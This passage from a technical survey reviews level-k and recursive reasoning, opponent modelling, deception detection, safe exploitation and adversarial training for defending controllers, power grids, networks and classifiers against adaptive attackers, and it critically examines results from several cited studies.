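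This can stop the cycle without making the defender secure. If the fractions follow a Poisson distribution with an average level of 1.5, then from level 2 upwards every defender guards the larger target and every attacker hits the smaller one. The policies no longer change with depth, but the defender loses 1 in every round.

If all the lower levels are equally likely, the calculation is the same as fictitious play, with levels in place of rounds. The average over many levels then approaches the equilibrium, but each level still picks a single action. A defender would have to pick its level at random from a long list to get close to a loss of 2/3.

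### Beliefs about beliefs

In 2005, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced the interactive partially observable decision process, in which players, unlike level-k players, revise their view of the opponent as they play. The defender holds a belief $b(s,m)$ about the state of the plant $s$ and a model $m$ of the attacker. The model covers the attacker's goals and beliefs, possibly including its beliefs about the defender's beliefs. A defender of depth $\ell$ considers attackers of depth $\ell-1$, who consider defenders of depth $\ell-2$, and so on. A player of depth 0 treats its opponent's actions as noise in the plant.

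When the defender takes action $d$ and observes $o$, it updates its belief as follows:

$$b'(s',m') \propto \sum_{s,m} b(s,m) \sum_a P(a\mid m)\,T(s'\mid s,d,a)\,O(o\mid s',d,a) \sum_z Z(z\mid s',d,a)\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[m' = U(m,a,z)\bigr].$$

The defender uses each model to predict the attacker's action $a$, then uses the transition rule $T$ to predict the plant's next state. It weights each possibility by $O$, the probability of the observation under that possibility. The last sum is over the attacker's possible observations. Each observation $z$ has probability $Z$ and changes the attacker's model from $m$ to $U(m,a,z)$. The final factor is 1 if this updated model matches $m'$ and 0 otherwise.

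This takes much more computation at greater depth because the defender must calculate the probabilities $P(a\mid m)$ itself. To do so, it has to solve the attacker's planning problem for every model it considers, and each of those problems contains further planning problems for the defender. With 10 candidate models at each depth, a defender of depth 3 faces up to 1,000 problems at the lowest level. The update $U$ also repeats the whole calculation one level down.

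The number of models also grows during play. If the attacker has two actions and two possible observations, each model can split into four at every step, so one model can become about a million after 10 steps. The one-sided games described earlier avoid this growth because they need only one belief.

### Drift and strike on a power grid

Lee and colleagues avoid nested beliefs by giving each player a policy that maps a short summary of its memory to an action. Because the level k−1 opponent is fixed, ordinary reinforcement learning can find the level-k policy. They tested this on a simulated power line with a substation at one end, a generator at the other and customers in between.

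The attacker has taken over the generator's reactive power, which delivers no net energy but shifts the voltage along the line. The defender still controls the substation's voltage and can change it by 0.02 per step, on a scale where 1.0 is normal. The attacker earns a reward whenever the customers' voltage leaves 0.95 to 1.05. The defender's loss grows with the square of the voltage errors at the customers and the generator.

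Lee and colleagues wrote the level-0 policies by hand. The level-0 defender always moves the average of the two voltages towards 1.0, without considering what might happen next. The level-0 attacker uses a tactic they call drift and strike:

1. If the customers' voltage is below 1.0, it raises the generator's reactive power one notch per step. If the voltage is above 1.0, it lowers the reactive power.
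2. The defender compensates by moving the substation's voltage the other way.
3. Once a sudden reversal would push the customers' voltage more than 0.07 from normal, the attacker reverses as far as it can.
4. The defender, now badly positioned, needs several steps to recover.

The damage depends on the generator's reactive capacity. Below 0.8, in the model's units, the attacker never strikes. At 1.6 or above, the attacker makes the line oscillate almost regularly.

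The level-1 defender, trained against this attacker, did much better. For capacities from 0.8 to 1.4, it held the substation at 1.02, which kept the customers close to 1.0 and kept the attacker from settling on a direction to drift. This defence exploits the attacker's rule for choosing a direction, which Lee and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. An attacker with a different rule might not get stuck.

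The level-1 attacker, trained against the level-0 defender, learned to time its swings so that the defender's corrections added to them, and it sometimes delayed a move to get the defender back in step. At a capacity of 0.7, the attacker can move the customers' voltage by only about 0.04 on its own, and this timing added another 0.02. Against this attacker, the level-1 defender earned hardly any more reward than the level-0 defender. The level-2 defender learned to move out of step with the attacker, which reduced the swings.

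The level-2 attacker did no better than the level-1 attacker against any of the three defenders. Lee and colleagues suggest that the attacker's policy may be approaching a fixed point. This result is weak evidence for that, because the attacker in the guarding game makes the same choice at levels 2 and 3 but a different one at level 4. Training could also have failed to find a better attack. Lee and colleagues add that their model suits opponents who are new to each other. Players who have met before should have more accurate beliefs about what the other will do.

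### When the operator doesn't know whether an attacker is present

Operators rarely know that an attack is under way. *Cyber-Physical Security* (Backhaus, Bent and colleagues, 2013) keeps the same power line but makes the attacker's presence uncertain. It tests only a level-1 defender against the level-0 drift-and-strike attacker.

The defender looks for an attacker by checking whether the voltage at the generator moves in the same direction as its own changes at the substation. Repeated movements in opposite directions suggest an attack. Holding its voltage steady is the defender's best defence against drift and strike, but it also makes the attacker harder to detect, because the defender then has no changes of its own to compare.

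One defender trained without an attacker, and a second trained with an attacker in half of the simulations. When an attacker appeared at step 50 of a test, the drift misled the first defender. The second kept its voltage fairly steady, and the customers' voltage stayed in the acceptable range.

Training with realistic attack rates worked poorly because defenders who met the attacker in fewer than 10% of training runs saw too few attacks to learn from. Performance levelled off once the attack rate reached about 20%, so Backhaus and colleagues trained at that rate even when they assumed a 1% chance of attack in the evaluation.

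They then asked whether the generator is worth having if attackers might take it over. With a 1% chance of attack, each extra megawatt of capacity raised the defender's average loss by about 0.006 per one-minute step. They priced a voltage problem at \$300 and assumed one sensitive customer, which gives

$$0.006 \times 300 \times 60 = \$108 \text{ per megawatt-hour}.$$

The electricity is worth \$80 per megawatt-hour, so the generator would do more harm than good. At this rate of loss, it would break even if each problem cost about \$222. The \$108 includes voltage errors during normal operation, so attacks may account for only part of it, but a better attacker than drift and strike could only raise the cost for these defenders. The estimate is therefore useful for comparing designs but doesn't bound the damage.

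### Threatened Markov decision processes

The power-grid players finish training before they meet. Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, apply level-k reasoning to a defender who learns during play. Their threatened Markov decision process adds the attacker's action $b$ and the defender's forecast $p(b\mid s)$ to the usual model. The defender learns a value for each pair of actions and averages over the forecast when it plans ahead:

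$$Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_{b'} p(b'\mid s')\,Q(s',a',b')\right).$$

A level-1 defender forecasts the attacker's actions from how often the attacker has used each one. A level-2 defender runs a second learner that imitates a level-1 attacker, and uses that learner's policy as the forecast. Each extra level adds one table of values, so time and memory grow linearly with depth. Growth stays linear because the method keeps one model per level and assumes that both sides see each other's actions and rewards after every step.

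Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019) tested these learners in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, using a game with two boxes, one worth +50 and the other −50. The opponent kept a running estimate of how often the learner opened each box, weighted toward recent choices, and put the +50 in the box with the lower estimate. An ordinary Q-learner averaged close to −20. A level-1 learner that gradually forgot old observations averaged 0, and a level-2 learner averaged about +40, even though it modelled its opponent as a level-1 learner and this opponent wasn't one.

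The +40 measures how well the level-2 learner exploits a predictable opponent, but not how it performs in the worst case. The value of this game is 0, since either side can guarantee that average by flipping a coin. At the initial exploration rate, the learner opens its preferred box 95% of the time. An attacker who tracked its estimates, as in the attacks on Q-learning defenders, could put the −50 in that box and hold the learner to an average of −45.

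In other experiments, a level-3 learner exploited a level-2 opponent but failed against a level-1 opponent because it expected a more sophisticated one. In another match, against a level-2 opponent, both players used each action about half the time and the average reward was 0. Gallego and colleagues describe this as a Nash equilibrium, but the frequencies alone don't establish that, since a player who strictly alternates between two actions also uses each half the time and is completely predictable.

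They also tried a repeated game of chicken, in which a player who gives way to a stubborn opponent gets −2 and two stubborn players get −4 each. The level-2 learner beat an opponent that adapts to it, while the level-1 learner lost to the same opponent. Against LOQA, an opponent that deliberately shapes what others learn, the level-2 learner held out for LOQA to give way, which it never did, and both players ended up with −4. Gallego and colleagues conclude that no fixed level is best, and they favour learning which kind of opponent the learner faces.

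Gallego and colleagues' method assumes that the defender sees the attacker's actions and rewards. They argue that logs and forensic work usually reveal these afterwards. This is reasonable for attacks that leave traces, but an attacker who hides its goals could still mislead the level-2 learner.

### Recursive reasoning when payoffs are unknown

Bayesian optimisation is a way to search for good actions when each trial is expensive. It fits a statistical model to past results and then tries actions that either look good or are very uncertain. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *R2-B2*, add levels of reasoning to this search. A player scores each pair of actions by

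$$u_t(x_1,x_2) = \mu_{t-1}(x_1,x_2) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_1,x_2),$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted payoff, $\sigma$ is its uncertainty and $\beta_t$ sets how much the player explores. At level 0 the player picks its action at random from some distribution. At level 1 it maximises the average score over the opponent's level-0 distribution. At level 2 and above, it calculates the exact action that an opponent one level down would take, and responds to that.

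Dai and colleagues prove that a player at level 2 or above has regret of at most the order of $\sqrt{T\beta_T\gamma_T}$ after $T$ rounds if its opponent is exactly one level lower, where $\gamma_T$ measures how much $T$ rounds can reveal about the payoffs. This bound is better than the one for their best level-0 method, but the level-0 bound holds whatever the opponent does. A defender who moves up from that method therefore loses a guarantee that holds against any opponent, and gets the better bound only if it guesses the opponent's level correctly.

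The experiments tested the method on image classifiers. In each round the attacker alters an image, and the defender alters it again before the classifier sees it. The table gives the average number of successful attacks in 150 rounds when level-0 players search at random. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs.

| Attacker's level | Defender's level | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
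|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 70.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 12.8 | 113.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 25.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 70.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 54.0 |

Each side did better when it reasoned one level above the other. On CIFAR-10, moving from level 0 to level 2 nearly tripled the attacker's successes against a level-1 defender. Each column comes from a single image, which Dai and colleagues chose because it shows the effects clearly. They report similar results for other images.

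Their level-1 defender also faced Parsimonious, an existing attack that searches for harmful changes to an image by querying the classifier. Of 70 images that Parsimonious had attacked successfully without a defender, the defender stopped every attack on 53, forced the attack to use more than 3.5 times as many queries on 10, and failed early on the remaining 7. These results only cover a fixed attack that doesn't take a defender into account, with the defender moving last and seeing each altered image before responding.

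In zero-sum games, misjudging the opponent's reasoning depth hurt level-2 players more than level-1 players, because a level-2 player responds to one predicted action while a level-1 player prepares for a range of them. Dai and colleagues conclude that level 1 is more robust when the opponent's level is uncertain.

Another test applied the method to learned policies in a chase between two predators and one prey, where each action is a choice of all the settings of a policy. The prey did much better at level 1 than at level 0, mainly because it learned not to leave the playing area. Leaving is a bad idea whatever the predators do, so this improvement required little insight into their reasoning.

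*Recursive Reasoning-Based Training-Time Adversarial Machine Learning* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2022) applies recursive reasoning to attacks and defenses during training, in a method called R2T2. The attacker alters each batch of training data, and the defender tries to correct it before the model learns from it. A level-0 player does nothing. A level-$k$ player responds to a level-$(k-1)$ opponent using derivatives of the model up to order $k$ and treats all higher derivatives as zero. The computation needed for these derivatives grows exponentially with the order, so a player's level depends on how much computation it has available.

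In the guarding game, each higher level of reasoning only replaces one guess about the opponent with another. In R2T2, a higher level also gives the player a more accurate picture of how changes to the data affect the model. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that a high-level player can do well even against an opponent at a lower level than it expects. That argument doesn't apply to methods in which only the guess about the opponent changes.

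### The bilateral cognitive security game

*Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks* (Nguyen, Zhu and Teixeira, 2025) uses levels of reasoning to decide where to put sensors in a network of simple controlled systems. The attacker picks a fixed number of nodes and falsifies the information they send to their neighbours. The defender picks which nodes to monitor, and an alarm sounds if the signal at a monitored node becomes too large. For sensor placement $M$ and attacked nodes $A$, $Q(M,A)$ is the greatest disruption the attacker can cause without setting off an alarm.

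The two sides have different definitions of a level. The level-0 defender places its sensors at random. A level-k attacker responds to a defender at the same level, while a level-k defender prepares for every attacker at a lower level:

$$A_k = \arg\max_A Q(M_k,A), \qquad M_k = \arg\min_M\left[c(M) + \max_{i<k} Q(M,A_i)\right],$$

where $c(M)$ is the cost of the sensors. The defender guards against the worst of the lower levels instead of weighing them by probability, as it would in the cognitive hierarchy.

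Nguyen and colleagues show that the attacker does best by matching the defender's level, which follows from the definition of $A_k$ as the best response to $M_k$. In ordinary level-k numbering, the same attacker would be one level above the defender. Nguyen and colleagues call it cognitive resonance when both sides model each other accurately, and cognitive mismatch when either side's model is wrong. But by their definitions, the two sides can't both be right about the levels, because the attacker expects equal levels and the defender expects to be higher.

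The defender prefers to be one level above the attacker. The proof starts from the fact that $M_{\ell+1}$ minimises the defender's total cost against attackers up to level $\ell$, so

$$c(M_{\ell+1}) + \max_{i\le \ell} Q(M_{\ell+1},A_i) \;\le\; c(M_\ell) + Q(M_\ell,A_\ell).$$

If the two sensor costs are equal, they cancel, and moving up one level can't increase the disruption from $A_\ell$. Nguyen and colleagues assume that every sensor has the same price, but this makes the total costs equal only if both placements use the same number of sensors. Suppose each sensor costs 1, three sensors allow a disruption of 10 and two allow 10.5. Dropping a sensor saves the defender 0.5 overall, even though the disruption rises by 0.5. The increase can never exceed the price of the sensors saved. In the paper's example every placement uses three sensors, so the costs are equal and the disruption can't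 increase.

That example has 10 nodes, of which the attacker picks three. The middle column below is the most that any lower-level attacker can do to the defender, and the last column is the most that any attacker can do:

| Defender's level | Disruption from lower-level attackers | Worst-case disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 408 |
| 2 | 24 | 390 |
| 3 | 38 | 713 |
| 7 | 162 | 350 |
| 10 | 179 | 665 |
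| 11 | 195 | 322 |
| 17 | 316 | 316 |

The level-1 defender expects a disruption of at most 13 but can suffer 408. Extra depth sometimes raises the worst case, for example from 390 at level 2 to 713 at level 3. But the best achievable worst case is always at least the value in the middle column and at most the value in the last. A defender who calculates both therefore knows the most its worst case could still improve.

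Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the attacker makes the same choice at two consecutive levels, neither side changes its policy at any higher level. The defender has no new attack to prepare for, so it keeps its placement, and the attacker keeps its response. The same reasoning applies whenever the attacker repeats an earlier choice. In the example, the level-17 attacker picks the same nodes as the level-2 attacker, so the calculation could have stopped before level 18. There are only 120 ways to choose three nodes out of 10, so the process must end.

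Applying these rules to the guarding game breaks the cycle. Suppose the level-0 defender guards the larger target and the attacker hits the smaller one. The level-1 defender moves to the smaller target, and the attacker hits the larger. The level-2 defender prepares for both attacks and returns to the larger target, where it can lose at most 1. This is the best fixed choice, but a defender that randomises can limit its expected loss to 2/3 when the attacker can't see the guard. The sensor placements are fixed too, so convergence doesn't rule out a better randomised defence.

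The controllers in this game don't learn. Each node $i$, with state $x_i$, follows the fixed linear rule

$$u_i = -(\theta_i + A_{ii})x_i + \sum_j A_{ij}(x_j - x_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ and the coefficients $A_{ij}$ are constants and the sum covers the node's neighbours. The defender can move its sensors but can't change this rule. Linearity is also what allows Nguyen and colleagues to calculate $Q(M,A)$ by a standard optimisation method. For a learned, nonlinear controller, the defender would usually have to estimate it by training an attacker for each placement. The process could then stop at a placement that a better attacker would still defeat.

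## Responding when the attacker's depth of reasoning is unknown

A level-k defender does well when the attacker reasons exactly one level below it, and often does badly otherwise. A defender that doesn't know the attacker's level can prepare a response to each level in advance and decide during the engagement how to use them. It can estimate the level and play the matching response, average over the possible levels, or learn by trial and error which response to choose. It can also ignore levels and play an equilibrium policy.

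Estimating the attacker's level is simple and works best when the estimate is right, but it treats the most likely level as certain. Suppose the defender in the guarding game thinks the attacker will hit the smaller target with probability 0.6 and the larger with probability 0.4. If the defender responds only to the more likely attack, it guards the smaller target and loses 0.8 a round on average. It would lose only 0.6 by guarding the larger target.

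Averaging over the attacker's possible levels of reasoning, as in the cognitive hierarchy, finds the better choice because it accounts for how bad each mistake would be. It takes more computation, since the defender has to plan against a mixture of attackers, and it depends on having the right probabilities for the levels.

A defender can also use reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses among responses. Training rewards good results whether or not the policy can identify the attacker's level of reasoning. This works if the attackers used in training resemble the real one. The equilibrium policy does not need that assumption, but it does not exploit a weak attacker and can rarely be computed for a real controller.

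### Identifying the attacker in four steps

Identification can be very accurate when attackers don't disguise themselves. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) defend a simulated factory network against two scripted attackers that try to disrupt the server running the factory's operations. The direct attacker knows the network's layout and heads straight for that server, while the exploring attacker doesn't know the layout and scans widely.

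Foley and colleagues trained a specialist defender against each attacker and added a selector that picks one specialist at the fourth step. A hand-written rule is enough to make this choice, because the attacker is the exploring one if the defender has seen scans of two different hosts by then. Both this rule and a learned selector were right in all 1,000 test episodes. An earlier learned selector had recognised the direct attacker 77% of the time but never recognised the exploring one.

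The choice of specialist matters a great deal. The table gives the average loss over 100 steps, which rises with each compromised machine and each disruption of the server:

| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist against the direct attacker | 12.95 | 269.64 |
| Specialist against the exploring attacker | 24.91 | 17.71 |
| Learned selector with both specialists | 13.00 | 17.56 |

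Neither attacker tries to fake its type, but the exploring one could probably do so by delaying its second scan until the fifth step. If it then behaved as usual, the defender would lose about 270 instead of 18. A defender that always used the specialist for the exploring attacker would lose no more than 25 against either attacker. The selector does better than that defender only against the direct attacker, where it loses about 12 less per episode, so one successful fake would cancel the gain from about 21 of those episodes.

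This is a form of imitative deception. The defender could limit the damage by rechecking its choice of specialist after the fourth step, but it would then have to switch mid-attack, in a network the wrong specialist has been defending.

### Choosing among nine pretrained responses

*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of switching in a chase on a 25-by-25 grid. Two pursuers try to catch an evader before it reaches its destination. One flies above the buildings and sees a wide area. The other moves at the evader's height and sees less, but only it can catch the evader. The pursuers share what they see, but buildings often hide the evader from both.

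The evader has nine levels of reasoning, from 0 to 8. At level 0 it mixes shortest-path movement with random movement, and each higher level is an approximate best response to the pursuers one level down. The pursuers have nine policies, each trained against one evader level. The simulation draws the evader's level at random at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed. At every step, the pursuers choose which of their nine policies to follow.

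Kalanther and colleagues compare three ways of making that choice:

- An offline classifier estimates the evader's level and uses the response trained against it. Its training data come from episodes in which both sides kept one policy throughout.
- An on-policy classifier works the same way but trains on episodes that its own choices produced.
- A reward-trained chooser learns by reinforcement learning which response leads to the most reward, without estimating the level.

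The reward-trained chooser earned 11.2% more than the on-policy classifier and 19.8% more than the offline one. The offline classifier's accuracy began to fall after about five steps, probably because switching between policies led to situations missing from its training data. The on-policy classifier generally became more accurate during the episode. The offline classifier may also have had too little training data, since the dataset Kalanther and colleagues describe for it comes to about 3.6 million steps, while the other two methods trained on 40 million.

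Better identification therefore helped but didn't close the gap. One reason, as in the guarding game, is that the response to the most likely level can be a poor choice while other levels remain possible. Another is that each response learned to chase its evader from the start of an episode. Even when the pursuers know the level, the response to it may perform badly if other policies have moved them into positions it rarely or never encountered in training.

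Kalanther and colleagues tested this second explanation with a delayed oracle. A classifier chose the responses for the first $d$ steps, after which the pursuers learned the evader's true level and used the matching response until the end. The pursuers' results worsened quickly as $d$ increased. When the delay was long enough, they did worse than the reward-trained chooser, which never learns the level.

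Some of that decline was inevitable. If the oracle's answer arrives only after the episode ends, the test measures only the classifier, and the classifiers already did worse than the reward-trained chooser. Early mistakes may also have made it impossible for any response to catch the evader. A cleaner test would start all nine responses from the same mid-episode position and compare the results.

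The reward-trained chooser's behaviour is better evidence. It only sometimes used the response trained against the attacker's true level, and late in an episode it did so no more often than random choice would. Yet the matching response did 32% better on average than the others when each played from the start of an episode.

The chooser also reached about the same performance as a policy that learned the pursuers' movements directly, with 60% fewer training steps. Kalanther and colleagues exclude the steps used to train the nine responses, arguing that both methods need the same set of evaders. But the two highest pursuer policies aren't needed to produce any of the evaders, and training them took 40 million steps. The chooser saved at most 24 million, so it reduces total training only if the library already exists.

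These results are all averages over the nine evaders that the chooser trained against. The study doesn't include evaders that change level during the chase or train against the finished chooser. We therefore can't infer from the 11.2% advantage which method has the lowest worst-case loss.

### Opponents that change during play

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, average over levels against opponents that may keep learning. Their player first learns to predict how the environment responds to both sides' actions. It then builds a series of imagined opponents:

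1. Fit a model to the opponent's observed actions.
2. Simulate the opponent's best reply to a player who expects that model.
3. Train a new opponent model on those replies.
4. Repeat from the second step to get higher levels.

The player uses Bayes' rule to weight the imagined opponents by how well each explains the real opponent's recent actions, then responds to the weighted mixture. In a football game, a goalkeeper using this method won 64.2% of the time against shooters that modelled the goalkeeper's behaviour, compared with 31.1% for the best of four other methods. Against shooters that simply kept learning, the figures were 51.3% and 36.6%.

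Removing the higher imagined levels made little difference against fixed opponents but made the player do worse against those that learned or reasoned. Weighting all levels equally also worked less well against reasoning opponents than using Bayes' rule. However, none of the shooters planned their actions to distort the weights. An attacker who knew the method could act like one imagined opponent until the player gave that model a high weight, then act differently.

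### Detecting an opponent outside the model

A player using Bayes' rule can only choose among the opponents it has thought of, and in the interactive decision processes described earlier, a player of limited depth has no model of a deeper opponent. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy called the ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph). The player checks whether any opponent it can model would behave as this one does, and changes policy if none would, without trying to understand the deeper opponent.

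The player runs two tests on each type of opponent it can model. In one, it checks whether the opponent's actions look typical of that type. If the type's actions don't depend on the history, the player compares how often each action occurs with how often that type would take it. Otherwise it simulates many sequences of actions, compresses them with gzip, and checks whether the real sequence compresses about as well. A sequence with too many repeated actions compresses too well. In the other test, the player checks whether its total reward falls within the range that the simulations predict.

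The player permanently rules out any type that fails either test. Once no types are left, the player switches to a fallback policy. In a zero-sum game, this is the minimax policy, which limits the worst possible result. In games where both sides can gain from cooperation, the fallback is to stop cooperating for good, which hurts both sides but may deter the opponent from cheating.

Alon and colleagues' main experiment is of the second kind. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver part of one unit of money, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. The receiver believes that the sender either makes random offers or has a minimum it wants to keep. Refusing can push a sender with a minimum to offer more but doesn't affect a random sender, so the receiver should accept whatever a random sender offers.

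A sender that reasons more deeply exploits this by opening with a high offer. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and accepts the low ones that follow. Bayes' rule doesn't correct the mistake, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers. The deeper-reasoning sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected.

With the two tests in place, the sender had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total reward plausible. At one setting, the tests cut the ratio of the sender's reward to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still deceived the receiver by pretending to be random, and it could predict what would trigger the alarm because it knew how the tests worked.

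False alarms were the main problem. Under strict settings, the receiver often raised a false alarm about a truly random sender and then refused good offers for the rest of the game. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings and found none that was best against every sender. Some combinations cut the receiver's reward against a deceptive sender by more than half.

The zero-sum experiment uses the same three-action game as the earlier example of partial revelation. An informed player who bluffs against an opponent expecting honest play finishes about 7 points ahead on average, out of a possible 8. An opponent that reasons more deeply recognizes the bluff and exploits it to gain 2 points a round. When Alon and colleagues let the bluffer use the tests, it noticed that its opponent wasn't behaving as if deceived and returned to honest play, after which both sides earned 0.

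This result shows that the method can protect a bluffer from a better bluffer, but it does not show that the method protects the original victim. The fallback is also cautious, since the partial-revelation policy would guarantee the informed player an average of 1 per round.

False alarms do less harm in the guarding game, where the fallback never loses more than 2/3. Suppose the defender expects attackers to hit the larger target at least 80% of the time, so it always guards that target. It switches to the equilibrium policy if more than 30% of hits are on the smaller target. An attacker who knows this rule can stay just below the limit, but the defender then loses at most 0.3 a round. The limit works because every hit on the smaller target does the same damage. In a plant, however, a single rare action can do lasting harm before any frequency test detects it.

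### Limiting the loss when the model is wrong

The defender can also limit how much it loses before it notices a mistake. Suppose it believes that it faces a naive attacker who always hits the larger target. The more often it guards that target, the less it loses to the naive attacker and the more it can lose to one who adapts:

| Probability of guarding the larger target | Loss to the naive attacker | Worst-case loss | Exploitability |
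|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

If the defender accepts a worst-case loss of $2/3 + \varepsilon$, it can guard the larger target with probability $2/3 + \varepsilon$ and lose $2/3 - 2\varepsilon$ to the naive attacker. Each 0.01 added to the worst-case loss reduces the loss by 0.02 if the attacker is naive. This strategy is an ε-safe best response, the policy that does best against the defender's model of the attacker among those whose worst-case loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the game value.

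Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a related method called the restricted Nash response. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it, the opponent follows a fixed strategy with probability $w$ and otherwise plays rationally, knowing what the player believes. In the guarding game, the rational attacker hits the smaller target whenever the defender guards the larger one with a probability $p$ above 2/3. The defender's expected loss is then

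$$2w(1-p) + (1-w)p = 2w + (1-3w)p.$$

The defender should stay at the equilibrium if $w$ is below 1/3 and always guard the larger target if $w$ is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, every $p$ from 2/3 to 1 is equally good, including 0.8. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that every restricted Nash response is also an ε-safe best response for some $\varepsilon$. But in this small game, the defender has to set $\varepsilon$ directly to get a strategy between the two extremes.

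Larger games offer better compromises. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) computed a restricted response with $w = 0.5$ to a Leduc poker opponent with many small weaknesses. This response captured 46% of the gain of a full best response, with 6% of the exploitability.

Li and Huang's method starts from the equilibrium and changes policy only when it has evidence of a weakness:

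1. Count how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations.
2. Treat a frequency as a weakness only when its confidence interval is clearly separated from the equilibrium frequency.
3. Build an opponent model from the smallest deviations that fit the evidence.
4. Compute restricted responses to that model for several values of $w$.
5. Calculate the exact worst case of each one, and play it only if its exploitability is within a set budget.

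The final check doesn't use the opponent model, so a wrong model can reduce the player's gains but can't push its expected loss over the budget. With a budget of 0.15 per hand, a player who used the same evidence but switched at random between the equilibrium and a full best response had an exploitability of 2.04. Li and Huang's method stayed within the budget and gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that required strong proof before exploiting the opponent.

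The method needs a game small enough for an exact best-response calculation. For a large learned controller, a trained attacker would give only a lower bound on the worst case. The method can also have too little evidence to work with, and it confirmed few weaknesses in short matches of a larger version of Leduc.

Stricter forms of safe exploitation allow no expected loss beyond the game value. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) adapts this standard to players who have only an approximate equilibrium, replacing the game value with the worst-case payoff of the player's own strategy. In the guarding game, the strict standard rules out exploitation, because the equilibrium policy is the only one that never loses more than 2/3. The standard is more useful in games like poker, where an opponent can make mistakes that cost it money even against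 an equilibrium player.

A budget also limits what an attacker can gain by pretending to be naive. The attacker loses nothing by pretending while the defender plays the equilibrium policy, and it profits if the defender starts guarding the larger target more often and the attacker then switches to the smaller one. If the defender takes 20 rounds to notice the switch, always guarding the larger target loses about 6.7 more than the equilibrium policy would, but guarding it with probability 0.8 loses only 2.7 more.

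## Training a controller to hold against attackers that adapt

Nobody can compute an equilibrium policy for most learned controllers, so the usual substitute is to train them against attackers. The result depends on which attackers are used in training, so a proper test uses a new attacker trained against the finished controller.

### Alternating training

The simplest scheme alternates between the two sides:

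1. Freeze the controller and train an attacker against it.
2. Freeze the attacker and train the controller against it, usually with some ordinary practice mixed in.
3. Repeat until neither side improves or the compute runs out.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the form of adversarial training common in robotics, where the attacker disturbs a simulated robot and receives the negative of the controller's reward.

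If both sides find exact best responses and neither can improve, their policies form a Nash equilibrium. But the process may never reach an equilibrium. In the guarding game, for example, the two sides switch targets forever.

Making one side learn much more slowly than the other can stop this. Suppose the attacker always plays its best response, while the guard shifts its probabilities only slightly towards the target under attack. If the guard protects the larger target less than 2/3 of the time, the attacker chooses that target and the guard starts protecting it more. Above 2/3, the attacker switches to the smaller target and the guard shifts back, so its probabilities settle close to the equilibrium. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, cites a proof that this two-speed method converges in two-player zero-sum games with changing states, under some assumptions. The method requires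 the fast learner to stay near a best response, which a neural network stuck in a local optimum doesn't do.

Another approach estimates the value of every pair of actions in every state and solves a small matrix game at each state. Ding proves that one such method gets close to equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. The proof requires a table with an entry for every state, and exploration that favours actions with uncertain values. The deep learning version replaces the table with a neural network and explores by occasionally acting at random, so the proof does not cover it.

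### Populations and the double oracle method

Alternating training goes in circles because each side responds only to the opponent's latest policy. Population methods keep the old policies and train against a mixture of them. Fictitious self-play gives every past policy equal weight, while the double oracle method calculates the weights:

1. Start with a short list of policies for each side.
2. Play every defender policy against every attacker policy and record the average losses in a matrix.
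3. Solve this small game to get each side's equilibrium mixture.
4. Find each side's best response to the other's mixture, among all possible policies.
5. Add any response that does better than the current mixture and repeat. Stop when there is none.

If both sides of the guarding game start with only the larger target, and one side adds a policy at a time, the method takes three rounds:

| Round | Defender's mixture | Attacker's mixture | Loss in the small game | Policy to add |
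|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always guard the larger | Always hit the larger | 0 | Attacker: hit the smaller |
| 2 | Always guard the larger | Always hit the smaller | 1 | Defender: guard the smaller |
| 3 | Guard the larger with probability 2/3 | Hit the larger with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | None |

The stopping rule guarantees an equilibrium. If no attacker can cause more than the small game's loss against the defender's mixture, that loss is the defender's worst case. If no defender can lose less than this against the attacker's mixture, the value of the full game can't be lower. The defender's worst-case loss therefore equals the value of the full game, and the exploitability of the defender's mixture is 0.

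In a finite game the method must eventually stop, because there are only finitely many policies to add. This can take a very long time, since even a controller that reads ten yes-or-no signals and chooses between two actions has $2^{1024}$ deterministic policies.

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, apply the same method to large games. They use reinforcement learning to find the responses and simulation to fill in the matrix. If the trained attacker falls short of the true best response by at most $\delta_A$, and the trained defender by at most $\delta_D$, the exploitability when the method stops is at most

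$$\delta_A + \delta_D.$$

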